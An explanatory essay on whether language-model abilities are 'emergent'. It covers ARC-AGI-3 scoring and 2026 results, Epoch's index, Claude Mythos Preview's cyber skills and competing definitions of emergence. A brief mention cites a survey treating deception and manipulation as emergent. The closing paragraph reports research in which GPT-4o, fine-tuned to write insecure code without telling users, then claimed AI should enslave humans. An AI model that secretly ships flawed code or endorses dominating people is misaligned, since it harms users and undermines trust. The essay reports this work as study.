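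The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives launch scores of 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 0.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.1% for xAI's Grok 4.20. The scoring rule is part of the reason they are so low. On each level that a model finishes,

level score = (moves a typical person needed ÷ moves the model needed)²

If a person needs 20 moves to finish a level, a model scores 100% for finishing it in 20 moves, 25% for 40 and 6% for 80. Testers stop the model at 100 moves, five times the human number. Later levels count for more, so a model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, using four times as many moves as a person, would score 0.4%. The launch scores are therefore compatible with some early progress.

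The scoring could produce a jump by itself, as the metric argument holds, because a model that already finished every level could go from 6% to 100% just by wasting fewer moves. But *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's report on its September test of the model, describes a "more binary-like pattern" in frontier models, in which a model that has worked out the rules of a game generally plays about as efficiently as a person. If that's right, squaring the efficiency makes little difference, and the score mostly reflects how many levels the model has figured out. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what frontier models can do.

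### One model with twelve scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups, each at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The other setup, called the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations to fit the context window.

In the standard setup, the model's scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With no reasoning effort, it scored 35.2%, about twice its low-effort score. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level. The model's range across both setups was wider than the gap between the launch models and November's best on the standard setup.

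The setup had already caused a dispute in July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. OpenAI replied that the official setup discarded its model's reasoning after every action, and that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 when OpenAI ran the test with its own software. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

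The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models, while the adapter is closer to how a customer might use one. OpenAI's models rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September on the standard setup, but under the company's own settings the rise would start above 30%. The improvement is still large, but its size depends on software outside the model.

Even a score of zero can depend on that software. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness, a program that guides the model's play, which researchers wrote after studying three of the public games. On a variant of another game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On yet another, it scored 0% both ways. The first result shows that Opus 4.6 could play well with help, though some of the credit belongs to the harness's designers.

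### A steady line through many tests

An average can rise smoothly even if every score in it jumps. Suppose 40 benchmarks each jump from 0 to 100%, but at different model releases. Each jump adds only 2.5 points to the average, so the average rises steadily. Loss on general text can hide sudden gains in the same way.

Epoch doesn't take a plain average. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

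expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's place on the index, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise. Epoch estimates all three from the scores and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on a benchmark called WeirdML and about 13 on an earlier ARC-AGI test. At the index's usual pace of 14 points a year, the first gain takes two and a half years and the second takes 11 months.

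A steep benchmark can therefore make steady progress on the index look like a jump. ARC-AGI-3 seems to be even steeper. The table below uses scores from the standard setup. For November's models, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the score for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and quotes ARC Prize's score for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The last three index values come from Epoch's November newsletters and are rounded.

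| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | 7.8% | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.2% | 161.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2 | 62.7% | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 79% | 174 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | 70.3% | about 174 |

A curve of Epoch's type drawn through Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra has a slope of about 0.41, twice that of the earlier ARC-AGI test. On this curve, scores rise from 20% to 80% over about seven index points, or six months at the usual pace. The curve predicts 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is close to its actual score. But it predicts 7% for Opus 5, which scored 30%, and 93% for the two November models, which scored 70% and 79%.

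So the steepness of the test explains much of the rise, but only in hindsight. In March, every model scored close to zero, so nobody could have estimated the test's slope or difficulty from those scores. Nobody could have used the index to predict which of July's two models would do better, either, because they were half a point apart and the uncertainty on each was several points.

The jump may not have affected the index directly, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 among the outside leaderboards but not ARC-AGI-3.

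### Breaks in the index

If a change is broad enough, averaging doesn't hide it. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. One of them, o1-mini, scored 136.6 on the index, up from the previous record of 130 set 12 weeks earlier. At the old pace of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken about 13 months. The pace has since been 14 points a year.

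Developers had also changed how they trained and used the models, so this break didn't come from size alone. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly reports that models that don't reason at length before answering still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after years of growth in size. Extending a scaling curve for the older kind of model would have been a sensible way to forecast later models of that kind, but it wouldn't have helped forecast the new kind.

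Using data up to September 1, 2026, Epoch's trend line projected a record of 168.0 for November 12, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on November 9, about five months ahead of the line and at the top edge of the range. The comparison is rough because Epoch recalculates the whole index as results come in, which can shift earlier scores slightly. A single model near the edge isn't strong evidence of a new trend, though GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same a week later.

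A straight line on the index doesn't mean steady growth in what people care about. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the METR time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take a person. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means models can complete tasks about seven times as long each year. A high index score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

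### Why releases don't form a scaling curve

A graph of successive frontier releases has time on its horizontal axis, so it does not update the 2022 curves, which plotted performance against scale. The versions of GPT-3 differed mainly in size, but between frontier releases a developer may change the data, the training method, the size, the amount of reasoning and the surrounding software all at once. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment."

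The jump on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence that performance can change very quickly between releases, but poor evidence of emergence in the 2022 sense. A company could test for this kind of emergence by training a few smaller versions of GPT-6 Astra with the same method and publishing their scores.

The cause may matter less to someone preparing for a new model. An organization that had planned around July's scores would have been just as unprepared in September whether the improvement came from size or training.

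### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected organizations, which were to use it to secure important software. Anthropic said that the model "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills", meaning finding weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them (quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). This claim is about how much the skills improved, not whether anyone had trained the model for them or could have predicted them from earlier models.

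Epoch examined the two skills separately. To measure how well models exploit known weaknesses, it combined about 15 benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of its index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large improvement at this skill.

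The scoring doesn't easily explain this improvement. Much of it came from four sets of tests, including ExploitGym, which gives credit only for full success, and ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for each of 16 stages a model reaches. Epoch reports a big jump on both.

Partial credit would have made another test more informative. The UK's AISI ran models through a simulated attack on a computer network called Cooling Tower. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 out of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it at all. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about a third of the time, so earlier models may have had some ability to complete the attack despite scoring zero. AISI didn't give Mythos Preview's average progress through the stages, and Epoch had to leave the result out of its index.

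The opposite problem, tests that were too easy, had misled some early observers. On many of the benchmarks they used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, scores were close to the maximum and couldn't show how far ahead the better model was. Some observers had also seen results only for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger.

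The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organizations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so people were also looking much harder. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which vulnerabilities matter.

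### Ahead of which trend?

Whether Mythos Preview counts as a jump depends partly on which earlier trend it is compared with. AISI tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which means growing nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether this was the start of a new, faster trend.

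AISI's evaluation, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving rapidly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, similarly describes an accelerating path, with an earlier notable jump in February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. On these accounts, models already had the skill before April, but it was improving faster than forecast.

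Commentators also disagreed about the model's general ability. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that the writer Ramez Naam placed Mythos on Epoch's index and found that it was a jump above the trend for Anthropic's models but fit the trend for the industry. Anthropic had gone from well behind OpenAI to slightly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed whether the analysis was meaningful.

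### What outsiders would need to see

Outside testers can measure what a finished model does, but they usually can't find out how it learned to do it. To check a claim that nobody trained a model for cybersecurity, they would need to search its training text for security research and get a list of the tasks used in its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts. Even a list with no security exercises might not confirm the claim, because practice at writing and repairing code is partly practice at finding faults in it.

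ARC-AGI-3 has the same problem, although the foundation keeps most of the scored games secret. In its paper, the foundation argues that frontier models had been trained on data resembling ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally." In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the number code for colors from those tests, which was not in the prompt. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the secret games different from the public ones. This protects against memorized answers, but a developer could still generate thousands of similar games for practice, and outsiders could not rule that out without seeing the training data.

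Checking whether a skill appeared suddenly requires scores from smaller models trained the same way and from many checkpoints of the model itself. For example, the version of Mythos Preview released to partners scored much better than an early version, but scores from two versions aren't enough to tell whether the improvement was gradual.

Outsiders would also need the results that companies leave out. If a company tests a hundred skills and announces only the three that rose most, it will report large jumps even if the other 97 improved at the expected rate. Epoch tries to limit this selection in its general index by running some tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results.

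Anthropic published a good deal about Mythos Preview, including a 244-page model card, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. However, Mowshowitz quotes a passage about the model's general progress, apparently from that card, that describes the most direct evidence as the piece "we are least able to substantiate publicly" because the details are sensitive. The passage also says that external reviewers had received more of those details.

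Critics are in a worse position here than they were with PaLM, where Google's published list of training languages was enough to correct the story about Bengali. Secrecy is easier to justify for a model that can exploit software flaws, because publishing everything about its training could help people build another. A company could still release scores from a series of checkpoints without revealing the data or the method, which would at least show whether the skill had grown gradually or all at once.

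## What researchers mean by the word

People can agree about every score and still disagree about whether an ability emerged, because they mean different things by "emergent". Anna Rogers, who studies language models at the IT University of Copenhagen, has tried to find out what researchers mean by the word and whether they believe in emergent abilities.

### Asking the audience

In *A Sanity Check on Emergent Properties*, a talk at a language technology conference in Copenhagen, Rogers (2023) polled the audience before offering any definitions, and again after going through the definitions and the evidence.

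A later lecture by Rogers (2025), *Part 2. Facts on LLMs*, summarizes answers from 220 language-processing researchers and PhD students. For most of them, emergence meant roughly the same as generalization, and most didn't believe in it. In a July 2024 Bluesky post, Rogers specified that the most common meaning in her polls was a property that the training data doesn't account for. She said this meaning also gets the most headlines and has the least evidence behind it.

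The people polled had come to hear a skeptical talk, so these polls don't measure what the whole field thinks. If the total includes votes cast at the end of a talk, Rogers may have persuaded some of those voters.

The two results are also hard to combine, because two majorities among 220 people could have as few as two members in common. We can't assume that the people who rejected emergence were the ones who took it to mean generalization. And someone who did take it that way could reject it while accepting every curve in the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, who defined emergence by comparing small models with large ones. The polls are decent evidence that researchers use the word differently from its best-known definition, but poor evidence about whether that definition describes anything real.

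### Four senses and two abilities

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Rogers and Luccioni (2024) found at least four meanings of "emergent properties" in research on language models. Some researchers mean properties that a model has without explicit training for them. Others mean nearly the opposite, properties that a model learned from its training data, which Rogers and Luccioni would call learned. A third meaning is properties that large models have and small models lack, and a fourth adds the requirement that the change be sharp and unpredictable.

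They then split "without explicit training" in two. It could mean that the training data contained nothing relevant, or that it did and the developers didn't know. Leaving out the properties that are merely learned, there are four senses to try on the two best-known examples in the debate:

| Sense of "emergent" | Three-digit addition in GPT-3 | Bengali translation in PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| **Scale:** absent in small models, present in larger ones | Roughly yes: under 1% up to 6.7 billion parameters, 80.4% at 175 billion | Probably, though the smaller models also trained on less text |
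| **Sharpness:** the same, with a sudden and unpredictable rise | Partly: the rise was steep, but exact-match scoring exaggerated it and no forecast had failed | Unknown: too few models to compare |
| **Training data:** nothing in the data could have taught it | Unknown: OpenAI searched for the test problems, not for other sums | No: the data contained Bengali text and translations |
| **Developers' ignorance:** they didn't know the data taught it | Probably, if the data contained worked sums | Apparently yes, until Google's researchers counted the translations |

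Whether PaLM's ability in Bengali counts as emergent therefore depends on the definition, even if everyone agrees on the facts. Under the last definition, it stopped being emergent in 2023, when researchers looked through the training data, although PaLM itself hadn't changed.

Rogers and Luccioni dismiss that last sense. If it were right, they say, training a language model would be "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web." Their example is ChatGPT's chess, which consisted of plausible but often illegal moves. The web is full of records of chess games, so this shouldn't have surprised anyone. But even if developers' ignorance makes a bad definition of emergence, it matters for safety, because a company can't guard against an ability it doesn't know its model has, wherever the ability came from.

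They object to the scale sense because a larger model can learn more from its data, so if that data resembles the test, we should expect the larger model to do better. That seems right, but Wei and colleagues could accept it, since their definition doesn't mention what was in the data. The objection makes the jump less mysterious, but it doesn't show that there wasn't one.

Rogers and Luccioni also point out that other researchers have got small models to do few-shot tasks. Those models had a lot of extra help, such as reformatted questions, but Rogers and Luccioni reply that large models get help too, because researchers often use additional examples to find a prompt that works.

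### Two kinds of unpredictability

Rogers and Luccioni mostly accept the metric argument about sharpness and add that there are too few models to tell whether any rise is sudden. They think testing more model sizes would probably show a smooth transition, but they don't test this themselves.

Rogers and Luccioni have a better objection to Wei's claim that some results can be predicted from models with a thousandth of the compute, while others can't be predicted even from models with half. The successful prediction was OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding performance. Rogers and Luccioni reply that OpenAI chose that test in advance and worked to make its scaling predictable, whereas nobody had planned the BIG-bench comparisons as forecasts. The difference may therefore partly reflect whether anyone tried to forecast the results. Hindsight neglect is a fairer example for Wei, because OpenAI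 itself presented it as hard to predict.

Wei also mixed the senses when explaining why emergent abilities are notable. One reason was that they are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. Another was that developers train a model "only" to predict the next word, without explicitly specifying these abilities. The second reason also applies to abilities that improve smoothly, so it can't be what makes the jumps special.

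Critics do the same thing. In *Why there are no emergent properties in Large Language Models* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), the cognitive scientist Mario Antoine Aoun first argues that the jumps come from the logarithmic axis, and that the rate of change would look almost constant on a linear one. This is an objection to sharpness, and it doesn't fit GPT-3's results on three-digit addition. The score rises by about 0.1 points per billion parameters up to 6.7 billion, by 1.2 from there to 13 billion, and by 0.4 after that.

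Aoun then argues that models can add only because they have seen similar sums in training. Even if this objection about training data is completely true, the jump could still be sharp. In this short article against "emergent properties", Aoun also cites the studies of metrics and in-context learning, and so attacks several different claims as if they were one.

Teaching material can oversimplify the dispute too. In its 2026 slides, the ReFORM Reading Group asks whether emergent abilities are real and gives Schaeffer and colleagues' answer as "no", despite the disclaimer in their paper. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published the same year, presents the 2022 definition alongside the objection, which is a safer way to introduce the dispute.

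### Can anyone test the training-data sense?

Rogers and Luccioni's main argument concerns the meaning that was most popular in the polls. To prove that an ability is emergent in this sense, someone has to show that the training data contained nothing that could have produced it. Outsiders can't do this for ChatGPT because OpenAI doesn't disclose its data. Even when the data is open, they say, researchers have no method for working out how much text, and what kind, contributed to a given answer. They conclude that there is no evidence for emergent properties of this kind. Rogers likewise writes in *A sanity check on emergent properties*, the abstract of her talk, that researchers have neither established that such properties exist nor worked out how to do so.

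Writing new test questions doesn't solve the problem. A search for exact matches misses similar questions, and Rogers and Luccioni cite a study in which about 30% of the test questions in three popular benchmarks had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training sets. A web search also can't find the difficult questions that researchers sent to GPT-3. They add that OpenAI might have trained its models on these questions, since its policy on using such data changed only in the spring of 2023.

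Changing the questions slightly isn't enough either. Researchers who tested GPT-4 with new questions and variations on them concluded that it had a very advanced "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe. At least two later studies concluded the opposite.

In a 2025 dispute, for example, Ashery and colleagues had paired language models in a "naming game", a classic coordination exercise, and reported that the models spontaneously developed conventions like human social norms. Barrie and Tornberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, replied that the models were reproducing conventions from their training data, and showed that the models recognized the structure of the game. Recognition makes this explanation plausible, but a model could recognize a game and still work out a convention while playing it. If the two explanations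 predict the same behavior, as the title implies, observing more games won't show which is correct.

The best reply to Rogers and Luccioni is that researchers can sometimes control the training data instead of searching it. Google's researchers did this for translation in 2023, when they trained the same models with and without the translated passages. Their filters were imperfect, and retraining a frontier model this way would be very expensive. Still, Google's team had published the method before Rogers and Luccioni's paper came out at ICML.

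Small networks allow stricter tests. Nanda and colleagues chose exactly which sums their grokking network trained on, so they knew that the other sums it learned to solve were not in its training data.

Counting the possible problems can also rule out memorization. There are only a million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, so the web could contain a good share of their sums. There are nearly 10³⁰ pairs of fifteen-digit numbers, vastly more than the number of tokens in any training set, so a model that reliably adds them can't have memorized the answers. Aoun gave 126,541,478,975,317 + 97,631,257,998,631 as a sum that a language model would get wrong because it would not be in its training data. But some of the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained could add 40-digit numbers after training on shorter ones.

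Rogers and Luccioni could answer that all these networks trained on addition, so they did learn to add from their data. The disagreement is about what counts as training data for an ability. If only data on the same problem counts, many abilities go beyond the data, but if anything that helps counts, none do, because a language model learns everything it can do from its data. In one of her slides, Rogers asks when we would call GPT-3's ability to translate French emergent. Would it be enough for the data to have no texts paired with their translations, or would it also need to have no translated word lists, no word lists at all, or even no French?

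The paper with Luccioni doesn't specify a point on this scale, so its conclusion is less informative than it sounds. The demand for evidence is reasonable, but anyone who makes it has to say what the data must not contain.

This problem arises even for in-context learning, which Lu and colleagues used to explain other abilities. Rogers cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which it appeared only in transformers, and only when related items came in clusters in the training data and many items were rare. In-context learning therefore seems to depend on the structure of the data, but it is unclear whether data with that structure counts as training for it.

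### A simpler description at a higher level

Krakauer and colleagues think that most research on language models uses the word "emergence" too loosely, and that "learning" or "compression" would usually do. All three work at the Santa Fe Institute, a center for the study of complex systems.

Their minimum standard for emergence is a new, simpler description of a system that still predicts what it will do. For example, someone can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass, without tracking the position of every molecule. In a language model, the parameters and the activity they produce would correspond to the molecules. The simpler description would be a small set of internal variables that explains how the model does a task.

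They list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- adding parts produces a new internal organization
- the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and the new state can be described more simply
- the model forms compressed representations and uses them
- it finds a small "alphabet" of elements from which it can build up the rest
- it can use what it learned on one task to solve others

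Some researchers argue that a sudden rise in scores isn't enough to make an ability emergent. They compare it to a computer program whose performance jumps when someone writes the last loop, which nobody would call emergence. The example is also a good argument against the view that proving a jump is real would settle whether it's emergent.

By this standard, GPT-3's addition scores can't show emergence, because they measure its answers rather than its internal organization. The case for Nanda's grokking network is stronger, because its method can be reduced to rotation at five frequencies. Krakauer's team doesn't discuss this network, but the network seems to meet their conditions about compression and a small alphabet. Calling PaLM's Bengali translation emergent would require similar evidence, such as an internal representation of meaning that both languages share and that the model demonstrably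 uses when translating.

Their own example is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside it. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even about this example, because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", which would be much less of a simplification than a representation of the board. They also see only weak evidence that the network used the representation to predict moves.

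### Knowledge in and knowledge out

They also distinguish two ways emergence can happen. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts following simple rules produce something complex, as when atoms of silicon and oxygen form a quartz crystal that generates electricity under pressure. Nobody designed or trained the atoms to do that. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system such as a brain or an economy takes in information from a complex environment and adapts to it.

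Language models are clearly knowledge-in systems, which makes claims that their abilities are emergent harder to establish. Training adjusts each parameter on a vast amount of human writing, so a complicated ability may simply reflect complicated input. Krakauer and colleagues argue that the more language already encodes about the world, the weaker a claim of emergence becomes. In the extreme case, a model would match each regularity in its data separately, without forming a simpler representation of anything.

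This resembles Rogers and Luccioni's worry about training data, but they ask whether the data could have taught the ability, while Krakauer's team grants that it did and asks what the model learned from it. A model that had read millions of sums could still pass the team's test if it had turned them into a compact method for adding.

Few people can apply the test, because it requires access to a model's internals and a great deal of skilled work, even for one simple task. It also doesn't help a developer predict what the next model will be able to do. A model could learn to break into computer systems through a huge, disorganized set of special cases, fail all five conditions, and be just as dangerous as a model that met them.

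### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as using such simplified descriptions internally to solve a broad range of problems. Calculators are extremely capable, but they can't draw an analogy between two of their functions or adapt one into something new. A gifted mathematician can do "more with less", explaining many things with a few ideas and little energy. In September 2025, the team wrote that language models showed emergent capability at best and that their emergent intelligence was unproven.

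Many researchers seem to doubt that current language models are intelligent. In June 2025, Rogers reported on a survey about intelligence with 303 responses. Respondents agreed most on generalization, adaptability and reasoning as criteria. The number who called current language models intelligent, with ChatGPT as the example, fell between the numbers who said the same of amoebas and of ants.

Part of this judgment now looks dated. Krakauer's team emphasizes solving new problems quickly and with little effort, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 measures. The sharp rise in scores on that test during 2026 is good evidence that models can learn efficiently, at least as measured by the number of moves they need. The test doesn't measure energy use, and researchers would again have to look inside a model to learn whether it solves the games with a few general ideas or a very large number of tricks.

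### Broader uses of the word

Krakauer and colleagues cite the survey by Berti and colleagues as an example of how the field lost Anderson's original point. They say it covers around 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with abilities that appear discontinuously as models or data grow. This criticism is a little unfair, because a survey has to report how people use a word. It applies better to researchers who cite Anderson for a general idea of emergence and then look only for jumps in ability.

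Berti and colleagues stretch the term further. They cover reasoning models and agents as well as ordinary language models, and they discuss deception and manipulation as emergent harmful behaviors. Some of this has little to do with size. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, so a skill that appears at that stage may be what they were rewarding. A harmful behavior might be an unwanted side effect of the same rewards, which would be worrying but would not show that the behavior appears suddenly as models grow.

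Havlík, the philosopher who objected to Lu's theory of in-context learning, defends emergence in a stronger sense. Havlík argues that the abilities of neural networks are emergent in the same way as many natural phenomena, because they arise from the interaction of many simple components and nobody can derive them from the components one at a time. Havlík adds that people built these systems without fully knowing how or why they work. On this view, arguments about metrics and thresholds are largely irrelevant to whether the abilities are emergent.

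Rogers and Luccioni agree that a language model is emergent in something close to the philosophers' sense, like a tornado, which consists of dust and debris but behaves quite differently from either. They find this unexciting because, they say, it is also true of most deep learning models, including a very simple network that sorts reviews into positive and negative. A definition that covers all of these can't be used to explain what is special about three-digit addition at 175 billion parameters.

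The definitions also differ on whether explaining how a model works could count for or against emergence. Rogers and Luccioni call language models emergent in this sense because the weights don't explain what the models encode, "at least at the current state of interpretability research". Better research might therefore mean that the models no longer qualify as emergent. For Krakauer's team, finding a simple mechanism inside the network is what would establish emergence.

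In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues extended the word to a side effect of fine-tuning, which they called "emergent misalignment." After they trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user, it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. "Emergent" here means that narrow training had a broad effect that the training examples didn't spell out. This claim doesn't depend on a jump between model sizes, so the metric argument doesn't apply. Betley and colleagues tested the claim by changing the fine-tuning data. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, the harmful answers didn't appear.
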